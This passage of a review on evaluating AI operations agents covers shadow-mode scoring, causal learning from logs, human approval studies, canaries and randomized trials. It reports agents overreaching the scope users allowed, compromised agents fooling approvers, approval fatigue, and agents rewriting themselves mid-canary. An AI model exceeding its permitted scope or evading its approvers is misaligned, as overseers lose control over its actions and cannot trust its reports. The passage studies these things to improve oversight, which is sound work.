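| Switch off the leaking feature, at 3:05 | Disagreement | Whether it would have worked as well or better |
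| No recommendation | Abstention | Whether the agent was right to leave it to a person |

A recommendation that matches the engineer's action but comes after it shouldn't count as agreement, because the agent reads live data and may be reporting what the engineer has just done. Engineers also often try several fixes. If one restarts checkout at 3:10 and rolls it back at 3:40, a recommendation to roll back matches only the second action. The team needs to decide beforehand which action counts. The last one before recovery is a natural choice, although the service may have recovered for some other reason.

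Precision and recall together summarize the results better than either does alone. Suppose the agent makes recommendations in 80 of 100 incidents, and 60 of them match what people did. Its precision is 75% (60 of 80 recommendations) and its recall is 60% (60 of 100 incidents). An agent could raise its precision by making recommendations only when the answer was obvious, but its recall would then fall.

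Neither rate shows who was right when the agent and the engineer disagreed, because only the engineer's fix was applied. A team can ask experts to judge the disputed cases without telling them which recommendation came from the agent or what happened next. This is better than assuming the engineer was right, but the result is still opinion. Zhao and colleagues warn that an expert may accept a recommendation because the records it cites look familiar, even if the evidence against it is missing. If the team can reproduce the fault in a sandbox, it can also try both fixes there.

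The best-documented read-only deployment, Google's Incident Hypothesis, avoids this problem by measuring time to mitigate instead of agreement. The tool gathers monitoring data, logs and similar past incidents, and gives the on-call engineer one likely cause with steps to check it. The engineer still makes every change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that average time to mitigate fell by 10% in an A/B test, which compared incidents with and without the tool.

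Engineers saw the advice, so this wasn't strictly shadow mode. But measuring how quickly incidents ended, whether or not the engineer followed the advice, is a practical way to avoid having to judge whether the engineer or the advice was right. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents or a margin of error. It also reports a 44% reduction for a related tool that builds dashboards during an incident, but only for "supported incidents" and without describing a comparison group. If the tool supports mainly familiar problems, some of that reduction may be due to the type of incident rather than the dashboards.

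### Learning from logs of past actions

Many companies have years of records showing what people or simple rules did during incidents and how long recovery took. Using these records to compare how well actions work can be misleading, because they also reflect how people or rules chose each action.

Microsoft faced this problem with servers that stopped responding. Each server hosts several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that customers rent. The control software could reboot the server or redeploy its virtual machines to a healthy server. An older set of rules chose between these actions based on hardware type and a few diagnostic signals.

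Here is an invented example of how such a log can mislead. Suppose 100 servers have frozen software and 100 have faulty hardware, and the old rules usually reboot the former and redeploy from the latter:

| | Rebooted | Average downtime | Redeployed | Average downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen software | 90 | 5 minutes | 10 | 8 minutes |
| Faulty hardware | 10 | 40 minutes | 90 | 20 minutes |
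| All servers | 100 | 8.5 minutes | 100 | 18.8 minutes |

Redeploying everything would cause less downtime than rebooting everything, even though rebooting looks more than twice as good. Downtime would average 14 minutes if the company redeployed everything and 22.5 minutes if it rebooted everything, because half of the servers would take 40 minutes to recover if rebooted. Choosing by type of fault would lower the average to 12.5 minutes. The type of fault is a confounder, meaning it affects both the choice of action and the outcome. The solution is to compare the actions within each type of fault, then weight the results by how common each type is.

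*DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) did this with far more than two groups. Deoxys is a statistical model, not a language-model agent. It chooses between rebooting and redeploying, and the team first trained it on 20,218 events from one month of Microsoft's logs.

Deoxys uses a method called double machine learning. For each event, one model predicts the downtime from the diagnostic signals, and another predicts how likely the old rules were to redeploy. Deoxys then compares both predictions with what happened. Suppose the models predict 10 minutes of downtime and an 80% chance of redeployment for a server, but the rules rebooted it instead and it was down for 16 minutes. One such case proves nothing, but if many similar servers are down longer than predicted when they are unexpectedly not redeployed, redeploying probably shortens downtime for servers of that kind.

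A third model, a causal forest, sorts servers into groups and estimates the effect for each, with a range of uncertainty. If the estimated difference between the actions is close to zero and the range is wide, Deoxys falls back on the old rules. This happened in about 2.3% of requests. In a separate live test, the fallback left downtime about the same but reduced interruptions to virtual machines by 18.1%. There are other overrides, such as when a server fails more than ten times in ten days. It is then redeployed whatever the model recommends, and people look for the cause.

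Like inverse weighting, the method works only if the recorded signals account for whatever influenced both the choice of action and the downtime, and if the log contains both actions for similar servers. The first condition is more plausible for choices made under Microsoft's old rules than for choices made by people, because the rules could use only the signals the software supplied.

### Deoxys offline and live

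Zhang and colleagues first tested Deoxys offline, on 10,000 events in a simulator based on past failures. Average downtime was 4.8 units, about 14% less than the 5.6 for the best of the other learning systems. (Microsoft keeps the real times confidential.) They also compared the model's choices with the old rules' decisions. The model would have chosen differently about a third of the time, and it estimated that these switches would shorten downtime. This resembles a shadow-mode test scored by the agent's own estimates. Those estimates could easily be too optimistic, because a model that picks the action with the best predicted result tends to pick actions it has overestimated.

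The live comparison didn't have this weakness. From February to June 2023, Microsoft randomly assigned servers in 23 regions to Deoxys or the old rules. Each server stayed in its group because a bad decision can cause the same server to fail again, and switching policies between failures would have mixed the effects of the two policies. Deoxys handled 802 events and the old rules handled 845. Average downtime was 53% lower with Deoxys, and median downtime was 49% lower.

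The live test confirms that a policy learned entirely from old logs can beat the policy that produced them. Its 53% result doesn't confirm the offline 14%, because the simulator compared Deoxys with other learning systems and the live test compared it with the old rules. The paper gives no confidence interval for the 53%, but with about 800 events per group, a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance unless a few very long outages dominated the average. That is unlikely, because the median fell by a similar amount.

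In a smaller part of the trial, Microsoft always rebooted a few servers and always redeployed from a few others. Deoxys had 24% less downtime than constant redeployment, which handled 106 events. Deoxys also had 53% less downtime than the old rules, which implies that constant redeployment would have cut downtime by about 38% compared with those rules (0.47 / 0.76 ≈ 0.62). Much of the improvement may therefore have been available without a causal model, although constant redeployment needs many more spare servers.

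Few teams with an operations agent could copy this approach directly. Deoxys had two possible actions and tens of thousands of examples. An agent on a live system might propose hundreds of changes, each with its own target and parameters, and most would appear in the log rarely or never. Old logs are more likely to help with a few frequent choices, such as whether to restart a service or roll it back. Even then, a team would have to record what the engineer knew at the time.

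## What human approvers catch: a controlled study and usage records

Replays, sandboxes and old logs leave out the approver, so they can't show how many bad proposals a person would stop. Measuring that requires both the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous proposals an approver refuses, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless proposals they refuse. The catch rate isn't enough by itself, because an approver who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every harmless proposal.

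Psychologists studied this kind of task long before there were AI agents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of how people review AI-written code, cites two of their findings. Mackworth showed that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, which is called the vigilance decrement. Other researchers found that people respond less to an alarm after repeated false alarms, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Automation bias is the related tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

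Clicking through an agent's prompts without reading them is usually called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity call it a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it on purpose.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

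Anthropic also put the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model checks actions and blocks those it judges too risky. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The check stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
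|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the person alone and about half a point more than the check alone, which stopped 89.0%.

People also did worse on the 116 commands that got past the check, refusing 5% of them compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but in this experiment people caught very little that the check missed.

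Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the check's rate stayed flat. That looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline could come from differences between testers, since people who approve everything without reading it get through more prompts.

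The 5% is also close to the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in everyday work. The testers and these users are different people doing different tasks. But if the testers refused ordinary prompts about as often as these users do, they could barely tell a dangerous command from a harmless one late in a session.

With the check in place, people might see fewer prompts and read each one more carefully, or they might read less carefully because they know the check is there. Even more careful reading wouldn't have made much difference here. If testers had refused the check's 116 misses at the early-session rate of 17%, the combined catch rate would have been about 91%.

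### Would an on-call engineer do better?

There are good reasons to think so. The testers didn't own the code, so they had little to lose and little background knowledge. An engineer asked to approve a rollback of the checkout service knows what the service depends on and will have to deal with the consequences. The engineer also knows that they are being asked to judge the change, which nobody had told the testers.

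The number of prompts matters too. An on-call engineer may see three proposals in a shift instead of fifty in a session, so the 17% is probably a fairer starting point than the 5%. The testers also saw only requests to run a command, while an approval step with a dry run and supporting evidence gives the approver more information.

Other differences point the opposite way. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but a rollback to the wrong version of checkout looks the same as a rollback to the right one. The engineer may be reading the request at four in the morning while customers can't pay.

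Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product that contains the check. A vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how many different ones there were. If they came from the categories of danger already described in the check's instructions, the check had an advantage. Before the results came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu said the main risks were far lower with auto mode than with an average human reviewer, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. That expectation doesn't make the result wrong. The check would probably still have come out ahead with different commands, though its lead of 800 to 6 could have been considerably smaller.

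Anthropic doesn't extend the result to production infrastructure, where it recommends in the same article that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also says that the check doesn't replace careful human review there. This advice is consistent with the experiment only if careful review catches much more than the testers did. That is plausible, but the experiment measured ordinary clicking, not careful review.

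### False alarms and unwritten limits

Every planted command was dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Measuring false alarms requires a separate test on harmless actions. In its earlier article, Anthropic reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, or about 40. The same version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

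An independent test on operations tasks gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and restarting services. Many of the instructions didn't state whose jobs or which services the agent was allowed to act on. Claude Code's check blocked 11 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of 52 that were within it (37%), a difference that could easily be chance.

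The check often lacked the information needed to recognize that an action was out of scope. Across the three products that Yang and colleagues tested, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. An engineer who knows that the payments team owns a server can refuse to restart it even if nobody wrote that down. Wang and colleagues argue that people should stay involved because some decisions depend on context that isn't in the prompt, and no model, however capable, can recover information it was never given.

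Anthropic's testers worked in someone else's environment, so they had no local knowledge to contribute. The half-point gain from adding a person may therefore be about the right estimate for commands that anyone should recognize as dangerous, but far too low for changes whose danger depends on local knowledge. No published experiment seems to have compared a check with approvers who know the system they are protecting.

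### Experiments outside Anthropic

Independent researchers have found higher catch rates, in smaller studies. The experiment on approval prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* had 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. There were four groups of 20, and each saw a different amount of information:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
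|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with groups this small the difference between the last two rows could be chance. For dangers that depended on a chain of earlier steps, each of those two groups approved 7 of 30.

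Even with the least informative prompt, participants had a catch rate more than three times that of Anthropic's testers. This is probably because half the requests they saw were malicious, so they soon learned to expect them. On a live system, bad proposals should be much rarer, so false alarms matter more. If 10 of 1,000 proposals were dangerous and the rates in the table still held, switching from the least to the most informative prompt would lead people to stop about three more dangerous changes and refuse about 58 more harmless ones.

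*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of this overreach and let 94.1% of the necessary actions through. Some of the overreach was mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of these participants allowed. Only 21% let the agent announce publicly that the user was traveling.

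Yan's results also cast doubt on whether people judge better when they see fewer prompts. For a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. This group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. A third group wrote rules in advance, chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Part of the third group joined after random assignment had ended, so that comparison is weaker. Participants spent only about two minutes on all their decisions, which is too short to test fatigue.

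Approvers who rely on the agent's own account may also miss signs that it has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as screening job applicants, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they checked whether the agent's process made sense and paid less attention to the content. Expertise may therefore not help an on-call engineer notice a compromised agent if the evidence in the approval request comes from that agent.

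Oversight is sometimes more effective. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and oversaw an agent on eight others. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### What approval rates can tell us

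Usage records cover far more decisions than any experiment. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in its earlier article. But users refuse 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Many approvers may well not be reading the proposals, but the 97% approval rate often taken as proof can't establish that. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 30 of which are bad. One approver reads everything and refuses exactly those 30. Another refuses 30 at random and catches about one bad proposal. Both approve 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which proposals were bad, which is why the planted commands are more informative than millions of ordinary clicks.

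The contrast with plans is better evidence, because it shows that users push back when they have something to judge. But people refuse plans for many reasons, including to ask for a different design. A high refusal rate for plans suggests that people read them, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

Approval rates also exclude actions that users let run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow whole programming languages, which in practice has the same effect. It also says that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. To measure how much human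 review its agent receives, a team would have to count the actions that ran without a prompt as well as the prompts.

People who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work for a long coding task, but it's less useful when a single command deletes a database in a second.

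Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 38% of whom worked on production systems. Of all respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were about as likely to do this as the rest (61% and 67%). Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported it more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

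Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve changes to production configuration or destructive commands without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a comparison gives people something concrete to check, which would also be a reason to show approvers a dry run.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked the agent's actions depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time they had. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from past approvals which actions to stop asking about could therefore be learning from approvals people gave because they were tired.

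Prompts can also tell people too little, even when they read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

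### Do people become less careful with experience?

The best long-run data come from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. It covers 11,429 of their reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

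Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, they may have had too much to review, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. The changes hadn't become smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habit fits best, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less.

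That evidence is weaker than it looks because better code would also produce more approvals, and reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the code improved, and they acknowledge that approving more of it would be reasonable if it did. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also found that reviewers' behavior changed, but it did not find the decline in the language of their comments that earlier research might predict. In its data, approval rates rose steadily, with no sudden shift.

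*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to separate these effects. It divides the effect of automated advice at a given time, τ, into two parts:

τ = δ + Δ

Here δ is the immediate effect, and Δ is the habituation effect that comes from repeated exposure. Δ can be beneficial if people learn from experience to follow a tool more when it's right and less when it's wrong. To find out whether Δ is harmful or beneficial, researchers need to know whether the advice was correct each time, as well as how often people followed it.

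The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data is harder to explain as learning, because every planted command was dangerous. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester might reasonably have concluded that the next one was probably harmless too, and that reasoning makes an approver miss the rare dangerous command.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, to see how auto mode performed in real use. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database.

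Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures don't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Cautious engineers may keep manual approval for work on production databases and use auto mode for side projects, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. Auto mode could also look more dangerous than it is, since its sessions may last longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

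The rates also cover only flagged sessions, which could make one mode look safer even if both were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 24 in each involve serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if attempts that the check blocked also triggered flags. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag, how many sessions it graded or what share of all sessions they were.

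Assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of sessions would solve both problems. Auto mode became the default in August 2026, which may also allow a better comparison, because many users changed modes without deciding to. Researchers could compare these users' sessions before and after the switch with those of business customers whose default stayed the same for longer.

### The missing long-term studies

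None of these studies followed on-call engineers who approve an agent's changes to a live system. As of August 2026, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* found no study focused mainly on how people work with an operations agent over the long term. Existing evaluations measure, for example, whether an incident's owner found the diagnosis correct or readable, but not whether approvers tire of reviewing or engineers lose the skill to diagnose faults themselves.

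According to the survey, these effects are likely to differ with experience. Junior engineers may benefit more from an agent's guidance but be less able to spot a plausible mistake. Senior engineers may catch subtler errors but lose more time to long explanations. The survey suggests regular exercises without the agent to keep skills up. These are reasonable predictions from older research on automation, but nobody has yet tested them on operations agents.

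A team could start by measuring its own approvers. During drills, it could occasionally plant a wrong proposal, such as a rollback to a version that doesn't work with the current database, and block the software from running it even if someone approves. Approvers should know that this happens, but not when. If approvers refused 15 of 30 planted proposals in a year, the catch rate would be 50%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 67%. That interval is too wide to detect a gradual decline, but narrow enough to tell whether the team's approvers do better than Anthropic's testers did.

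## Automatic changes to a small part of the system: randomized trials and canaries

In canary-automatic mode, an agent acts without approval, but only on a small part of the live system. Engineers use a canary to catch a harmful change before it reaches everyone, so a change can pass without having helped anyone. Statisticians also like to start small, but they use a randomized trial to estimate how much an action helps or harms on average.

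Suppose the checkout agent installs version 41 on one server, and the team watches the next 1,000 requests there. About 1% of requests normally fail, so the team expects 10 errors and sets the software to reverse the change at 20. This canary has a 98% chance of catching a change that triples the error rate, but only a 12% chance of catching one that raises it to 1.5%. A limit of 15 errors would catch about half of these smaller increases, but it would also reverse 8% of harmless changes.

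A longer canary would detect smaller effects, but only the effects of that one rollback, because all the requests to the server are evidence about a single decision by the agent. To find out whether the agent's decisions are good in general, a team needs many incidents and must randomly choose which ones the agent handles.

| | Canary that checks for damage | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop a harmful change early | Estimate the average effect of an action or an agent |
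| What the team counts | Requests or servers during one change | Incidents, servers or users across many decisions |
| Result | Reverse or continue | An effect with a margin of error |
| Meaning of a good result | No large damage so far | The action helped, by roughly this much |

### Running a canary for an agent

The team first limits what the agent can reach, for example to one checkout server in twenty and to the rollback tool. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests further limits on the customers exposed, the number of tool calls, the data the agent may use, its running time and its budget. The agent's credentials should enforce as many of these limits as possible, since an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt.

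The next step is to choose a control group that runs at the same time. Comparing a server with its own record from an hour earlier would mix the effect of the change with that of the afternoon rush. For the memory leak, the best control is probably a server that the team restarts at the same moment but leaves on version 42, so that both servers begin with empty memory and differ only in version.

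Before the agent acts, the team sets the metrics, the duration and the stopping rule. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends specifying the limits, the measurements that would reveal a breach, the rollback action and the time allowed for it. Someone also needs clear authority to stop the canary. For checkout, the rule might be to reverse the change within two minutes if errors reach twice the control's rate, and otherwise to wait two hours. Version 42 took about an hour to cause trouble, so a twenty-minute canary could easily miss the same fault in version 41.

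The agent then makes the change, and software compares the two groups from the start, because a change can be unsafe while it is under way even if the end result is correct. For example, taking several servers out of service at once to reinstall them might overload the rest.

Depending on the result, the software reverses the change or extends it, for example to five servers and then to all twenty, with a comparison at each stage. The same survey argues that a test doesn't yet measure safe autonomy if it can't show whether the agent would have rolled back. A team can check whether the agent rolls back by deliberately introducing a bad change. Malik reports that automatic rollbacks occurred in "a small percentage" of attempts and all finished on time, but without a count it's hard to know how thoroughly real faults tested them. Even twenty clean canaries in a row are compatible, by the rule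 of three, with about one change in seven being harmful.

Canary waiting times also delay changes, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect them to become a bottleneck as AI speeds up the writing of code. They want automated checks that can assess a system's health faster. For example, a check that tracked memory growth might detect the checkout leak within minutes, before it causes errors.

### Why the agent must stay the same

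A team may also want to put a new version of the agent itself through a canary. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* concerns agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories or workflows, and it assigns each update one of four states:

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Candidate | The agent has produced an update, and the team has frozen it |
| Audit-passed | On fresh test cases, the update beat the current version, kept its protected abilities within set margins and broke no mandatory rule |
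| Canary | The update runs on the live system within fixed limits |
| Committed | The update becomes the standing version |

An update that fails the audit goes no further. If it fails the canary, the team restores the previous version.

The agent must not change itself during the canary, because the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed the audit. Suppose an agent fixes 45 of its first 50 incidents, rewrites its instructions, and then fixes 35 of the next 50. Its overall success rate is 80%, so a team whose rule is to widen the canary at 75% would widen it, even though the current version fixed only 70% of its incidents.

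Many agents save notes after each incident, so this can happen without anyone planning it. The team can freeze the notes or treat each new set as a new candidate. A fingerprint of the whole configuration would reveal a change. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which covers agents that control physical machines, compares deployment tools partly by whether this fingerprint stays the same throughout the canary.

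The four-state process has been tested only in a simulation, which examined the audit. In one condition, the scoring software rated updates too highly, so harmful updates looked like improvements. A rule that relied on the scores alone accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while a rule that first measured how inflated the scores were accepted none. But when the sample used for that measurement was unrepresentative, the second rule failed in all 3,000. In one worked example, the second rule also needs 84,564 observations per metric for the first candidate alone, far more than most operations teams could collect.

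### Narya's experiments on failing servers

The best-documented production experiment with automatic repairs is older than agents built on language models. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that Microsoft introduced in 2019 for the servers behind its Azure cloud. Narya predicts which servers, or nodes, are about to fail and acts before they do.

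In one example from the paper, Narya predicted a 70% chance that a node with 16 virtual machines would fail, and nobody acted. The node crashed 31 hours later, when it had 17 virtual machines. All of them went offline, and Azure took 74 minutes to recreate them elsewhere.

Acting on every prediction isn't obviously right, though. About a fifth of the predictions are false alarms, and moving a virtual machine can interrupt it. Azure originally gave every flagged node the same treatment, so it had no way of knowing whether another would have been better. Narya instead chooses from a fixed set of actions:

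| Action | What happens to the node |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | It keeps running as before |
| Avoid | New virtual machines go elsewhere where possible |
| Block, move, return | It takes no new machines, existing ones move away if they can, and it later returns to service |
| Block, move, repair | The same, but it ends up with technicians |
| Block and soft reboot | Its operating system restarts while the virtual machines' state is preserved |

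The "do nothing" option is essential because, without it, the experiment could only compare the treatments with one another. Including it means deliberately leaving some customers on machines that will probably fail.

Each experiment covers one type of predicted failure, and its units are requests to deal with a flagged node. To assign an action, Narya uses a hash function to turn the node's identifier and the experiment's name into a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same input. With four actions, each gets a quarter of the possible numbers. A node that Narya flags twice in one experiment therefore gets the same action both times, which keeps the effects of different actions separate, as in the Deoxys trial. Another experiment has a different name, so Narya assigns actions to the nodes anew.

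Narya's main measure is the annual interruption rate:

AIR = (interruptions ÷ total running time of all virtual machines, in days) × 365 × 100

This gives the number of interruptions per 100 virtual machines per year. If 1,000 machines run for 30 days and have 5 interruptions, the rate is 5 / 30,000 × 365 × 100 ≈ 6.1. Levy and colleagues prefer this rate to total downtime because long outages had become rare on Azure and customers may mind several short interruptions more than one long one.

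Narya starts measuring an action's results when it selects the action. Moving machines can take days, while doing nothing is immediate, so if measurement began with the action, unrelated reboots during the wait would be included in the results for doing nothing but not in those for moving. A node also stays in its assigned group even if another rule overrides the action, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

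The trials produced some surprises, including one about a disk controller error. In old data, 85% of nodes with this error failed within a week, so the engineers expected that blocking the node and moving its machines would work much better than doing nothing. At first it hardly helped, because most nodes failed too quickly for the machines to move. Over several months, a benefit appeared, mostly from keeping new machines off the bad nodes, and interruptions from this error fell by about 28%. The team then tried the soft reboot, which had done well in a few offline tests. It failed on all 51 nodes where Narya attempted it, because the nodes didn't meet the conditions for it.

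Another trial sent some nodes with storage errors for repair and returned others to service. Compared with the old policy, interruptions were 25% lower during the trial and 50% lower once all such nodes were returned to service.

### From fixed groups to bandits

In an ordinary A/B test, half the nodes continue to get the worse action until the trial ends. The Narya trials that found a winner took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of about 30. Two others never found one, and three were still running when the paper appeared. To give fewer nodes the worse action, the team added a multi-armed bandit, which shifts nodes toward whichever action is doing better. Narya's version, Thompson sampling, chooses each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the results so far. If the results suggest a 70% chance that moving machines beats doing nothing, Narya moves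 them in 70% of cases.

A bandit can settle on the wrong action after a run of bad luck. Narya therefore waits for a minimum amount of data and keeps trying every action on at least 5% to 10% of nodes. In simulations of the disk-error trial without such safeguards, the bandit settled on one action 27% of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases that action was the worst one. Continuing to try every action also helps when the system changes. For one type of storage timeout, doing nothing seemed better in early 2020, but by late March moving machines was better, and the bandit switched.

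Levy and colleagues estimate that bandits would have caused 14.4% fewer interruptions than the A/B tests running in February and March 2020. They base this estimate on inverse weighting of the logs rather than a live comparison, which is possible only because Narya records each choice and its probability. Bandits make results harder to interpret because the mix of actions changes over time while other conditions are changing too. The team considers A/B tests safer and better suited to tracking several outcomes.

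Across nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by 26% compared with the old fixed policy. Always choosing the best of the tested actions would have reduced them by 35%. Both percentages cover only the Azure interruptions caused by the types of hardware failure that Narya targets.

The 26% is good evidence, but it is an estimate rather than a direct measurement from one large trial. The researchers projected the old action's results in each experiment onto all the flagged nodes. In July, a firmware update made one rule flag many more healthy nodes, and the estimated savings jumped because the old policy would have handled those nodes badly. The researchers corrected the figure by assuming that engineers would have fixed the old policy. The paper gives no margin of error for the 26%, although monthly savings mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

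Microsoft has since built Narya's methods into a larger system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, which began operating in 2024. According to *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, it covers more kinds of failure and adds contextual bandits, which take the circumstances of each case into account. Narya's simpler bandits learned separately for each type of failure. When the new system can't move a customer's machine, it warns the customer, who can then move it. The article reports that the system reduced reboots by a further 36% or more, but it doesn't describe the comparison, so this figure is weaker evidence than Narya's 26%.

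Microsoft's later Deoxys trial also randomized servers, but it assigned them to one of two policies that each chose between only two actions. A language-model agent can propose a different change each time, so a team would usually have to randomize whether the agent acts rather than which action it takes.

### Randomized trials with language models

In incident response, the clearest randomized result for a language-model tool is still the 10% cut in time to mitigate from Google's Incident Hypothesis, which gives advice but takes no action. Google also reports a figure of 44% for its dashboards but doesn't describe the comparison behind it, so the two figures aren't a good basis for judging which tool helps more.

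Meta reports a larger figure in *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that investigates incidents and leaves the fix to people. The time from detection to mitigation was about 52% lower in incidents where responders used the agent. This comparison was observational, and Ghosh and colleagues say only that the agent was "associated with" faster mitigation. Median mitigation times in their data differ more than tenfold between types of cause, so even a modest difference in the mix of incidents could produce much of the gap. The agent may still be very useful, but the 52% and 10% figures aren't comparable.

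The evidence is stronger for agents that tune recommendation systems, because each user can serve as an experimental unit. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia et al., 2026) describes an agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that proposes changes to how the app recommends products. People can block a proposal that would endanger the system, but they don't judge whether it will work. Each version ran on 10% of live traffic against a control group of the same size.

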